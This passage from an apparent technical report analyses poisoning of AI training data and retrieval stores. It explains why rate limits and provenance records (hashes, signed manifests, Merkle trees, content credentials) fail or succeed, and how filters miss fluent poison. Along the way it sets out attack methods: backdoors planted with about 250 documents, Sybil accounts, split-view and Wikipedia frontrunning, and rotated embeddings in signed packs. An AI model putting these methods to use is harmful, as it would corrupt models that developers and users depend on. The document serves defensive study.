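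An invented subject is the easiest target because no genuine page competes for the top places. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim they could reliably change any answer they chose. A false page about gas cylinders would have to compete with manufacturers' manuals, and the experiment does not show how well it would do.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite the network's websites.

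Researchers disagree about what such citations mean. Some think the network publishes in bulk so that AI systems will pick up its claims, and that the citations show the plan is working. Others think chatbots cite the network when they can't find anything better. If someone asks about an obscure rumour in the rumour's own words, the network's pages may be the only close match, and a search engine would return them whatever their publisher intended. A shortage of reliable sources on a subject is called a *data void*. Liu and colleagues deliberately created one by inventing a concept, and most of the platforms cited the planted posts.

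Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose, but they predict different patterns. If the network can outrank good sources, chatbots should also cite it on subjects that reputable outlets cover thoroughly. If the cause is a shortage of sources, the citations should cluster around obscure claims and mostly disappear once a reliable outlet writes about them. The remedies also differ, because blocking the network's websites would remove its pages from the results but leave the void for another site to fill.

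A citation also does not show that the chatbot endorsed the claim, since it may have cited the page to dispute it. It does not show that the network has influenced any model's training either, since the chatbot may have found the page by searching the web.

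## Why does rate control not stop poisoned content?

Rate control does little against poisoning, although it may seem a natural defence against a bulk publisher like the Pravda network. *Rate control* is any limit on how many requests, submissions or bytes a source may send in a given time, and websites use it routinely. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defined the reply "429 Too Many Requests" for it, with the example of a site that allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour. Such limits work well against floods, but a limiter doesn't check a document's content, and many poisoning attacks need so few documents that they fit within limits meant for honest users.

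### The token bucket

Many rate limiters use an algorithm called the *token bucket*. These tokens are permits to send something and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that language models process. Suppose the sailing club runs a forum that allows each account five posts an hour. The forum software keeps a separate bucket for every account, which is just a stored number of tokens. It starts at five and can't go higher. When a post arrives, the software does the following:

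1. It identifies the account and looks up its bucket.
2. It adds the tokens earned since the last update, one for every 12 minutes, and discards any above five.
3. If the bucket holds at least one token, it removes one and accepts the post.
4. If the bucket is empty, it rejects the post or holds it until a token is available.

If the bucket held n₀ tokens at time t₀, refills at rate r and has capacity b, then at time t it holds

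n(t) = min(b, n₀ + r(t − t₀))

An account that starts with a full bucket can therefore make at most b + rt posts in a period of length t. The capacity b allows a short burst, and r limits the long-run average posting rate.

Network equipment applies the same method to packets, the small units in which networks carry data. *A Single Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999) specifies a version in which a packet of B bytes needs B tokens. It has two buckets, and the second refills only while the first is full. The equipment marks a packet green if the first bucket holds enough tokens, yellow if only the second does, and red if neither does. A network might then drop the red packets and carry the yellow ones when it has room. The mark depends on the packet's size, its arrival time and the tokens left. In one mode, it also depends on a colour that other equipment gave the packet earlier.

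Web services often count requests instead of bytes. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) is a draft standard for telling software how much of its allowance is left. It lists three units for measuring that allowance: requests, bytes of content, and concurrent requests. A server can keep separate allowances for different users, applications or parts of a site. The draft states that these fields are not meant for authorisation or other access control.

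A rate limiter acts on the number, source, timing and size of items, none of which shows whether a post is true. If a forum member writes that a gas cylinder lasts "ten years" instead of the correct "three years", the post uses one token either way. Under a byte limit, the false version uses slightly less of the allowance, because "ten" is two letters shorter than "three".

### A threshold and a waiting time

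A flood does harm through its speed. Take a server that can answer 200 requests a second and normally receives 50. An attacker at one address sends 1,000 more. The backlog grows by 50 + 1,000 − 200 = 850 requests a second, and after ten minutes 510,000 requests are waiting. If the server accepts at most 10 requests a second from any one address, the load drops to 60 a second and no backlog forms. In general, when requests arrive at a rate λ and the server's capacity is C, the backlog grows at

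λ − C

whenever that is above zero. Lowering λ reduces the harm directly, and lowering it below C removes the harm.

Poisoning does harm through a total that builds up over time. Let k be the number of poisoned items that the pipeline has accepted, and k* the number that the attack needs. If the limit is r items per identity per day and the attacker has s identities, k grows by at most r × s a day. The attacker therefore has to wait

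k* / (r × s)

days. Halving the limit doubles the wait, but k* stays the same and the attack still works at the end of it. Real attacks don't have a perfectly sharp threshold, since success usually rises with the number of poisoned items, but the same formula gives the wait for any number the attacker chooses.

The limits and numbers of accounts in this table are illustrative. The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which that many documents planted a backdoor. The figure of 6,300 comments is how many an attacker would have to post for about 250 to survive text extraction and filtering, based on estimates by Graf and colleagues.

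| What the attacker needs | Limit per account | Accounts | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passages in a retrieval store | 5 an hour | 1 | 1 hour |
| 250 documents | 5 an hour | 1 | about 2 days |
| 250 documents | 5 a day | 1 | 50 days |
| 250 documents | 5 a day | 50 | 1 day |
| 6,300 comments | 5 an hour | 1 | 7.5 weeks |
| 6,300 comments | 5 an hour | 50 | about 1 day |

The formula omits the burst that a token bucket allows. On the sailing club's forum, an attacker with a full bucket could post all five passages at once.

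Waiting several weeks rarely hinders someone trying to poison training data, because developers combine crawls from many years and a page that stays online can enter any later snapshot. Publishing slowly would weaken the attack only if a model lost the effect of each poisoned document before it reached the next one. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't happen, since their largest model learned the backdoor even though it processed, on average, about a billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents.

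### One attacker with many identities

A per-source limit works only if the operator can tell sources apart. Nottingham and Fielding leave this to the server, which might recognise a user by login details or by a cookie, a small file the site stores in the user's browser. Anyone can delete a cookie and, on many sites, open a second account. *Sybil identities* are accounts, sites or addresses that look independent but belong to one party. They increase s in the formula, so using 50 accounts instead of one cuts the wait to a fiftieth.

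Operators respond by applying several rate limits at once. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, can limit unregistered and new users by IP address and by subnet (a block of neighbouring addresses), as well as by account. Several new accounts on one home connection then share a single allowance. An attacker can get around this by renting addresses on unrelated networks.

Sites can also limit how fast people create identities. Wikipedia gives temporary accounts to people who edit without registering, and some of them collect dozens in a week by clearing their cookies or changing browsers. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers plan their work, would cut the limit on new temporary accounts from six a day to two, with further limits of four a week and six a month. The maximum over a 30-day month would fall from 180 accounts to six. However, the limit has to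 apply to something other than the account, such as an IP address, so an attacker with many addresses gets a separate allowance for each.

Floods can also come from many addresses. In the example above, 1,000 hijacked devices sending 10 requests a second each would overwhelm the server without exceeding the per-address limit. But the attacker has to keep them all sending throughout the outage, whereas a poisoner can use each identity once and abandon it.

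An attacker who spreads comments over many websites doesn't need extra accounts. Following Graf and colleagues' estimate, the attacker would try about 190,000 pages. If every page were on a different website, no site would receive more than one comment, and a limit of one comment per person per day would have no effect. The attacker's outgoing traffic wouldn't stand out either. Over 30 days, 190,000 attempts average between four and five a minute, which one ordinary computer can manage.

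The sites could combine their counts, but their comment software makes this difficult. Graf and colleagues found WordPress, a program for running websites, on 85.2% of the pages with comment sections that they counted. Many owners run WordPress on their own servers, and each copy counts only its own visitors. A hosted comment service could count one account's posts across all its client sites. Two such services, Facebook Comments and Disqus, appeared on 19.0% and 1.3% of the pages. Some pages used more than one system. In Graf and colleagues' tests, a standard WordPress installation accepted comments from scripts that had no account.

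### Content that the pipeline fetches

Rate limits usually apply to material that people submit, but a crawler requests pages from other people's servers. In split-view poisoning, the dataset's users fetch the altered images themselves. The attacker submits nothing, so a limit on submissions does not stop the attack.

Carlini and colleagues' logs show that some people downloaded the Conceptual 12M dataset in a few hours, while others took several weeks. If the researchers had put poisoned images on the domains they were logging, the slow downloaders would have received the same images as the fast ones.

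A well-behaved crawler spaces out its requests to avoid overloading a website, and its operator may cap the number of pages it takes from one site. The crawler can stay within both limits and still collect a single false page.

Websites also impose rate limits on crawlers, and Graf and colleagues note that these limits affect which pages end up in a crawl. A crawler turned away by a rate limit may miss a correction, just as it would during a flood of requests. A retrieval system that searches the web also fetches pages itself when a customer asks a question, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything further.

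### What rate control achieves

The main purpose of rate control is to protect capacity. Refusing requests also uses some capacity, so Nottingham and Fielding advise that a server under attack may do better to drop connections than to send a refusal for each request.

Rate control also slows very large injections. Filling 0.1% of the training text of a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 5.2 million comments of 50 tokens each. At five comments an hour, posting them would take one account almost 120 years, or 1,000 accounts about six weeks, even if every comment passed the filters. Rate control is therefore more useful against availability poisoning, which usually requires more text, than against a targeted false claim.

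Third, rate limits give moderators time to check content. A burst of bad edits can overwhelm moderators and leave false content up longer, so a limit that protects their capacity also protects integrity. In an old request to Wikimedia's developers, a user called neil described vandals who renamed Wikipedia pages faster than administrators could block them and move the pages back. He asked for a limit of about one move a minute for everyone except administrators, counted by IP address so that extra accounts wouldn't help.

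Limits can also reduce the cleanup. OpenDev's *Add a conservative page creation rate limit* describes a change to a wiki where most spam came from newly created pages. The change restricted users who were not on a trusted list to five new pages a day. Its author didn't expect it to affect many spam accounts, but wrote that it at least put an upper limit on the cleanup. A volunteer who can check 100 new pages a day could keep up with 20 restricted accounts, even if they all reached the limit.

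The extra time helps only if someone uses it to read the content. Carlini and colleagues estimate that, of the edits eventually reverted on the English Wikipedia, editors revert about 50% within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Holding back each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted moderators would therefore cut the vandalism in it to about a fifth. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would instead protect an estimated 89.5% of them. The researchers warn that this protection would be weaker if an attacker used Sybil accounts to restore each false edit after editors removed it. Both measures work because editors read the articles during the delay, and neither is a rate limit, since both apply even to someone who makes a single edit.

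Graf and colleagues recommend that comment platforms limit posting rates, require logins, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive or unusual comments. They expect these measures to reduce the share of pages on which an outsider can place text. The login requirement and moderation would probably provide most of the protection against an attacker who leaves one comment per site. The rate limit would matter more against someone who posts thousands of comments on a few large sites.

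### When a limit could protect integrity

A rate limit can prevent poisoning if the attacker runs out of time. Let D be the number of days during which poisoned items can accumulate before the operator uses or discards the data. Ignoring bursts, the limit keeps the total below the threshold if

r × s × D < k*

The condition is easiest to meet when identities are scarce (small s), the data is short-lived (small D) and the attack needs many items (large k*).

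For example, a company might retrain a model every Monday on the past week's customer ratings, after checking each customer's identity and allowing one rating a day. One dishonest customer could then supply at most seven ratings. An attack that needed 250 would take 36 customers, and starting earlier wouldn't help if the company restarts from a clean model each week, because the old ratings would be gone. If the company instead continues training last week's model, the effects of earlier poison can carry over. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

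The condition is much harder to meet for a retrieval store. If five passages are enough to change an answer, the attacker's accounts together must add fewer than five for as long as documents stay in the store. If one passage is enough, the rate limit must be zero. The shop's employees could hardly do their jobs even under the first limit, since one new life jacket might come with a manual, a safety notice and a price list.

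Stricter limits also hinder honest contributors more. Wikipedia limits how many accounts people can create from one IP address in an hour, and everyone at a training workshop may share one address, so organisers had to ask developers for an exemption in advance. According to a Wikimedia Phabricator task, at least two exemptions in six weeks were not in place when the event started. The proposal to restrict temporary accounts would also affect well-meaning people who make dozens of good edits in private browser windows and lose their account each time they close one. The developers hoped the limit would encourage them to register.

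Experienced contributors can need very high limits because they use automated tools for maintenance, such as correcting the same mistake across hundreds of articles. When a developer asked French-speaking contributors about limiting ordinary users' edits, they considered the idea harmful and counterproductive, according to another Wikimedia Phabricator task. Developers later abandoned a proposed limit of 1,000 edits a minute because nobody had shown a need for it. Established users were then limited to 90 edits a minute, according to a comment in a separate Wikimedia Phabricator task, so they could make 250 edits in less than three minutes. A limit this high can stop a runaway program but is unlikely to stop a careful poisoner.

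Per-account limits can also favour the attacker, because honest people usually have one account. With a limit of five posts a day, an attacker with 50 accounts can post the false servicing interval 250 times, while a life-jacket technician with one account can post only five corrections.

### Speed and total influence

A rate limit restricts how quickly a source can add material, while a cap on influence restricts the total it can ever contribute. If a developer accepts at most m items from each source, an attacker with s sources can place at most m × s items, however long the attack lasts. An attack that needs k* items therefore needs at least k*/m sources. With a cap of five documents per source, for example, placing 250 documents would require 50 sources. A rate limit with a very long window begins to work like a cap, as with the proposed limit of six temporary accounts a month.

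Caps on influence, like rate limits, depend on counting sources correctly. An attacker could buy 50 domains for $500, at an illustrative $10 each, and commenting on other people's websites would cost even less. If the 250 surviving comments were on 250 different sites, a cap that counted by website would treat them as coming from 250 independent sources.

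## What can provenance records prove about data?

Rate limits and caps depend on who supplies data and how much they supply, so they can miss a single altered page that arrives on schedule and at the expected size. A developer can reject that page by using *provenance*, a record of where data came from, who handled it and whether it has changed since. The simplest record is a list of hashes, and the fullest is a signed history of every processing step. All these records can reveal changes made after they were created, but they can't detect false statements that were already in the data.

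### A hash for every item

Carlini and colleagues proposed hashes as the remedy for split-view poisoning, in which the content at a listed web address changes after the list comes out. When the maintainer first collects an image x, they compute its hash H(x) with a function such as SHA-256 and publish it beside the address and caption. Someone who later downloads an image x′ from that address keeps it only if

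H(x′) = H(x)

A swapped photograph has a different hash, so the downloader discards it.

A hash check detects any change to a file since the dataset's maintainer hashed it. The user still has to trust that the maintainer hashed a good image and gives everyone the same list of hashes. If the maintainer adds hashes to an old dataset but didn't keep the original images, they can only hash what the websites serve that day, which may already include a swapped image.

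A hash can reveal changes only to the data it covers. One release of LAION-5B, a list of five billion images, came with hashes of each address and caption but not of the image, so checking them would not have revealed a swapped image.

Hashes can reveal altered data only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face-image datasets, had image hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate script.

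### The cost of strict checks

Websites often make ordinary changes to images, such as recompressing them, cropping them or replacing them with sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original images from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict hash check would have discarded 62% of the images still online.

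About 175 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images (43%) had also changed by April 2022, five months after the dataset's release. The researchers had no original files to hash, so they compared embeddings of the images and counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity fell below 0.99. Hashes would probably have flagged more, because recompressing an image changes its file but hardly affects its embedding.

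The researchers found nothing malicious on the domains they examined, so a strict check would probably have removed a huge amount of mostly harmless data. But their experiment needed only 1,000 swapped images to attack this dataset. To exclude those, a developer would have had to discard about 175,000 other changed images for each poisoned one.

Unlike a SHA-256 hash, a *perceptual hash* stays the same or nearly the same after small visible changes to an image. COYO-700M's maintainers published perceptual hashes with their images. An attacker can defeat this check by adjusting a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, which is impractical with SHA-256. Storing the images centrally would avoid the problem, but few maintainers of such lists can do that.

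### Signed manifests

A *manifest* is a list of the files in a dataset with their hashes. If the manifest is stored on the same server as the files, an intruder who replaces a file can also replace its hash. *Caleta* (2026), a paper on running language models locally, points out that a hash comparison is only as secure as the way the user obtained the expected hash.

The maintainer can prevent this by signing the manifest. One signature protects every file, because changing a file changes its hash, which then no longer matches the manifest. The user verifies the signature with the maintainer's public key and then checks the files against the manifest. This reveals replaced, missing and added files even if the intruder controls the download server, as long as they don't have the private key.

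*Sentry* (2025) applies this method to datasets and models, which developers often download from public hubs such as Hugging Face. A standard statement describes the signed item, and a digital envelope holds the statement and its signature.

A user who relies on a signed manifest has to trust whoever holds the private key and needs a reliable way to get the matching public key. The signature on an old manifest also stays valid, so an attacker could serve last year's version of a dataset, including errors the maintainer has since corrected, unless the user's software records the latest version number and rejects earlier ones.

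### Merkle trees

A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes of all the documents in a dataset into one short value, the *root*. The software hashes each document, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one value is left.

Suppose the sailing shop has four documents: a manual, the club's page, a safety notice and a price list. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 hexadecimal digits, so this example uses invented three-digit hashes and a toy rule that combines hashes a and b into the last three digits of 37a + 59b. Someone then changes "three years" to "ten years" on the club's page.

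| Value | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 214 | 214 |
| Club's page | 583 | 129 |
| Safety notice | 901 | 901 |
| Price list | 346 | 346 |
| Manual and club's page | 315 | 529 |
| Safety notice and price list | 751 | 751 |
| Root | 964 | 882 |

The new root shows that something has changed. To find the altered document, the software compares the two trees from the top down. The right half still has the value 751, so the change must be in the left half, and the hash of the manual is the same as before. (Anyone could find two documents that match under the toy rule, which is why real systems use SHA-256.)

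The shop can also prove that the club's page belongs to the dataset without sharing the other documents. It supplies the page, the manual's hash and the value 751, and the other party recalculates the root. The number of hashes the shop must supply grows only logarithmically with the number of documents. For the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication in the Olmo 3 pipeline, 34 hashes (about one kilobyte) would be enough.

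*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) uses a Merkle tree to protect a set of labelled sound recordings. Each bottom-level hash covers the recording's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files, so changing a label alters the root even if the recording stays the same. The training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if the root is wrong.

The paper also suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, where people can add entries but nobody can quietly remove them. Carlini and colleagues want something similar for web datasets, modelled on Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A dishonest maintainer could give one company a poisoned list and everyone else a clean one, both with valid signatures. A public log lets the company check that it has the same version as everyone else.

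A Merkle root published by a model's developer does not show how the developer used the data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes Merkle trees for recording the value of training data, warns that its method protects the records but does not prove that the training was done correctly. A developer could publish the root of a clean dataset and train on another. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore treats provenance as evidence of which datasets were eligible for training and adds separate cryptographic proofs of which batches were used.

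### Signed logs of each processing step

Training pipelines change data on purpose, so the hash of the text extracted from a page can't match the hash of the archived page. To connect the text to the page, a user needs a record of the extraction.

Software engineers have standards for recording provenance. *in-toto* is a framework for verifiable claims about the steps in making a piece of software. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) explains that *SLSA* provenance records what was built, what system built it, and the instructions, settings and components used. For a training corpus, each step could record the hash of its input, the program and settings it used, and the hash of its output, and sign the record. The next step would reject any input whose hash did not match the one in the signed record.

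Suppose the quality filter outputs a corpus whose Merkle root is 964, and an employee with storage access then changes a page. When the next program calculates the root, it gets 882 and stops. A signed log of these roots can therefore catch insiders who bypass the filters by writing directly to the processed corpus. Web-page hashes would not detect such a change.

A provenance log doesn't reveal a false comment that was already on a web page when the crawler arrived. Every later step would process the comment correctly and sign the result. Users must also trust the machines and people that hold the signing keys, since a compromised machine can sign a false account of its own work. If an employee loosens a filter through the official settings, the log records the change, but someone still has to read the log and recognise the problem.

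Other standards describe what went into a system. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for listing software components, now have versions that cover models and datasets. One tool described in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* marks whether each entry in its list was declared, inferred or left unresolved. A declared entry for a dataset is only someone's claim to have used it. Datasheets, which document a dataset's intended uses and limitations, also depend on the honesty and knowledge of the people who write them.

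### Content credentials

Content credentials attach a provenance record to an individual media file, such as a photograph. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard, and version 2.3 of the specification is dated 5 January 2026. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how a camera or program makes assertions about the file, such as how it was created or edited, then combines them into a claim, signs the claim and packages everything as a manifest. The system builds on existing standards, including X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use (C2PA, 2025).

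Credentials could help with harmless changes that cause ordinary hash checks to fail. If the sailing club resizes its photograph with software that supports the standard, the software can record the resizing and sign the new version. A downloader could then accept the smaller picture because its history is intact. An unrecorded change to the file would still invalidate the signature.

To rely on a provenance record, the downloader has to trust the signer and the organisation that issued the signer's certificate. C2PA bases its trust model on the signer's identity. A genuine photograph can also have a false caption, and a credential in the image file does not protect a caption stored separately in a dataset's list.

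Missing credentials are weak evidence of tampering. According to a World Privacy Forum report, C2PA calls for systems that let creators and publishers choose whether to take part, and its specifications allow people to remove some sensitive details. Some creators have good reasons to stay anonymous. A crawler that accepted only images with credentials would presumably reject far more harmless images than one that checked hashes.

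### Adoption

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets in their study and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. Six now have them, but these come from only two organisations, LAION (four) and Google (two). The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to the domains they bought. The check is optional, so it protects only people who switch it on.

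Three other large datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out after the researchers first released their paper, and none included image hashes. Nobody appears to have repeated the count for more recent datasets, so the share with hashes in 2026 is unknown. *AI Data Security*, official guidance from May 2025, still advised maintainers to publish hashes and users to check them.

The fuller records are available as standards and research software, but their availability is little evidence of how many developers use them for training data. *Caleta*'s first version, described in November 2026, compares files with a manifest but does not yet support signed manifests or public logs.

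### When to take a snapshot

Hashes don't prevent frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the site takes a snapshot of it. The snapshot would contain the false edit, and its hash would match. Carlini and colleagues proposed changing the timing of snapshots so that an attacker has to keep the false edit in place for longer than editors normally take to remove it.

Under the first method, Wikipedia would copy its articles in random order. An attacker who doesn't know when the software will reach an article has to keep the edit live throughout the copying period. If editors take an average time Δ to remove a false edit and copying takes time T, the share of articles protected is roughly

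1 − Δ/T

The researchers' estimate of about 90% protection over 24 hours comes from this formula, with Δ set to 2.5 hours for the English edition. If copying is spread over only five hours, protection falls to 50%. Small editions of Wikipedia take less time to copy, so their copying would have to be slowed deliberately.

The researchers consider their second method, holding the snapshot back for review, more comprehensive. Only trusted moderators should be able to change the held copy, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete correct text.

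Both methods depend on people noticing the false edit. The time this takes varies widely around the 2.5-hour average, and an attacker can choose an article that few people watch or a language with few moderators. A small change to a number in an obscure article might go unnoticed even with a delay of weeks. The researchers told Wikipedia about both methods but do not report that it adopted either. The 2025 guidance still describes Wikipedia's snapshots as happening twice a month at known times.

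### A valid signature on a false statement

Like the club secretary's signature on a wrong interval, each of the signed records shows who signed a statement and that it is unchanged, but not that it is true. An attacker who publishes the false interval on 50 websites can sign each site's pages with a different key, and all 50 signatures will be valid. The signatures would make later changes detectable, but they would not show that one person owned all 50 sites.

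Provenance is most useful when the user already knows which source to trust. The life jacket's manufacturer has the authority to set the servicing interval, so its valid signature on the manual is strong evidence that the manual gives the official figure. The shop can then reject an altered copy without knowing anything about gas cylinders. A signature on a forum post would only identify a key, and a developer would still have to decide whether the key's owner knows anything about life jackets.

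### Approved documents in a retrieval store

A company that runs a retrieval store has a better chance of knowing its sources, because it can decide which documents to admit. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested this with a system that answers questions about UK building rules. A manifest listed the official documents and their hashes. The attack then planted five false passages for each of 150 questions, and without a defence the system gave the attacker's figure for 33 of those questions.

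One of the defences withheld passages from any document that was not in the manifest, with no measurable loss of accuracy on the clean store. However, He warns that an attack success rate of zero does not mean that the filter detected the poison. The filter removes every unlisted document regardless of its content, so it would remove an unlisted amendment to the building rules whether the amendment was real or forged.

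He tested that case by leaving a legitimate amendment off the manifest. Accuracy again did not fall measurably, but only because the filter had a gap. The system, LightRAG, also builds a *knowledge graph*, a network of things and the relations between them, with a short description of each. The filter blocked the amendment's passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through these descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where He could measure it. The descriptions did not record which document they came from. The planted text reached the model the same way.

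He recommends checking and logging every document, including official amendments, before the software indexes it. Software that builds summaries or graphs from the documents would also have to keep each piece linked to its source. An urgent safety notice might then have to wait for approval, and the approver could still accept a convincing forgery.

### Embeddings that do not match their text

A retrieval store holds embeddings as well as text, and a valid signature on both does not show that the embeddings were computed from that text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied small devices that answer questions offline and receive new documents in signed packs. The packs usually include ready-made embeddings because computing them on the device is slow. In an earlier study, the researchers needed about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages on a Raspberry Pi 5, a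 small, cheap computer.

The device checked signatures, hashes, version order and the authority to change existing text, and these checks rejected all 12 attempts to tamper with the update process. But in the earlier study, a poisoned pack with a valid signature passed every check.

The newer attack alters only the embeddings in the pack and leaves the text harmless, so someone who reads the text will see nothing unusual. Suppose the embedding of a customer's question is at an angle of 40° to that of the correct passage and 45° to that of the closest wrong one, a *margin* of 5°. If an attacker who controls the pack turns the wrong passage's embedding more than 5° towards the question's, the wrong passage ranks first.

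The device could recompute each embedding and compare it with the one in the pack. It can't simply demand an exact match, because different processors and settings give slightly different results. If the device accepts any embedding whose cosine similarity to its own is at least τ, an attacker can turn an embedding by up to arccos τ. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis showed that the share of questions the attacker can affect is

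share of questions with margin < arccos τ

This table gives the results for one embedding model, using 3,648 questions for which the correct passage originally ranked first.

| Minimum similarity τ | Angle allowed | Attacker knows the exact question | Attacker knows only similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 62.2% |

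Even a requirement of 99.9% similarity leaves a quarter of the questions exposed to a well-informed attacker. The figures are an upper limit on the harm, because the wrong passage may be a near-copy of the correct one, and the attacker might have to alter a different embedding for each question.

The researchers also tested the effect on answers by adding a note to the store that the requested information was not available, and altering the note's embedding to get it retrieved. With τ at about 0.904, a level based on the errors of a faster, less precise way of computing embeddings, correct answers fell from 75% to 39% and refusals rose from 13% to 50%. With τ at 0.999, 74% of answers were correct, because the note was off-topic and such a small rotation of its embedding rarely got it retrieved.

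The simplest remedy is for the device to compute its own embeddings from the signed text and ignore the publisher's. Many databases also compress embeddings into short codes, which makes a similarity check even weaker. In a test with 57,638 documents, the researchers altered 60 compressed embeddings, and all 60 passed such a check. Having the verifier calculate the codes itself and replace the stored ones removed all 60 alterations. This protects the link between the text and its embedding, but false text would still get a correct embedding.

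### Official guidance

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on these records. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published it with the NSA, the FBI and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations that use AI and has no legal force of its own.

The agencies recommend hashes for stored and transmitted data, signatures on original data and on every revision, and an append-only record of changes. If a training database fails its certificate check, the operator should stop the training run and audit the database. The agencies adopt the remedies Carlini and colleagues proposed for lists of web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots. They also advise maintainers to download the content they list from time to time and remove or review anything that has changed. With a dataset like LAION-400M, that could mean reviewing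 175 million images.

Provenance records are less useful for general web crawls, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and a legitimate update can change the whole page. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between many websites, and advise organisations that can't check the data properly to avoid web crawls until better safeguards exist. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice without giving up most of their pretraining text.

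The agencies also want dataset and model providers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material. Such a certificate would rule out poison that somebody had already identified, but would give little assurance against false comments that nobody had noticed. The guidance calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor".

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. Article 10 requires suitable data governance, including attention to how the data was collected and where it came from. The datasets must also be as error-free and complete as possible for their intended purpose. Article 15(5) requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond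 to data poisoning.

Neither article requires hashes, signatures or any other particular record. A provider could use signed logs as evidence of where its data came from, but it would need other measures against false content in the original sources.

These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed most of the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. High-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also reports.

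## Can poisoned content be found by inspecting it?

A developer who wants to catch false statements has to examine the content itself, because a valid signature can't show whether a statement is true. Automated checks are good at finding poison that looks odd, such as strings of random characters. They mostly miss false statements in ordinary prose, because they measure a text's style, wording or similarity to other texts rather than its accuracy. Inspection works better in a small collection, where someone can compare each document with a source they trust.

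### Quality filters and deduplication

Training pipelines already discard most of what crawlers collect, but a filter lowers the share of poison in a corpus only if poisoned pages fail it more often than clean ones. If a share a of the poisoned pages passes and a share b of the clean pages passes, the filter multiplies the ratio of poisoned to clean pages by

a / b

For the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, this ratio was 5.5/7.2, or 0.76, and the difference from 1 could be due to chance. In one of their tests, a page containing a planted comment that claimed gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter.

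A filter can even increase the share of poison. Zhang and colleagues, who studied Poison Fountain, scored its text with the quality classifier used for DCLM-baseline, a public training dataset. The classifier passed 42.6% of the faulty text, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw crawl. Used alone, it would nearly quadruple the ratio of faulty to ordinary text.

They also tested three sets of poisoned data that earlier researchers had used to change models' behaviour. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some pipelines the poisoned version survived more often. In one set, which consisted of fake reviews, a rare trigger word lowered survival by 3.4 points. That entire loss came from a perplexity filter, which published pipelines leave out.

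A filter that removes poisoned and clean pages at the same rate still reduces the number of poisoned documents. This helps against backdoors because their success depends more on that number than on the poisoned share of the training data, so the attacker has to publish more to compensate.

Deduplication removes identical copies, so an attacker who published the same page 250 times might get only one copy into the corpus. But it had no effect on Graf and colleagues' planted comments, because the filter compared whole documents and each comment was on a different page. An attacker can also have a language model reword every copy.

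### Perplexity filters

Some attacks on retrieval add a string of tokens that a program has optimised to raise a passage's similarity to a question. The string usually reads as gibberish, which is hard to predict and so has high perplexity. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured the perplexity of several kinds of document with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. These are their results for Natural Questions, with strings optimised against a retriever called ANCE:

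| Document | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 143 |
| With an optimised string in one place | 5,726 |
| With the optimised tokens spread through the text | 12,021 |
| With the question added | 119 |
| Reworded by a language model to match the question | 74 |

A perplexity limit of 1,000 would separate the optimised strings from ordinary text, but it would miss the last two kinds of poison, which are easier to predict than an ordinary document. *MIRAGE* (2025) also reports that optimised strings stood out clearly, while the perplexity of fluent planted documents was statistically indistinguishable from that of genuine ones.

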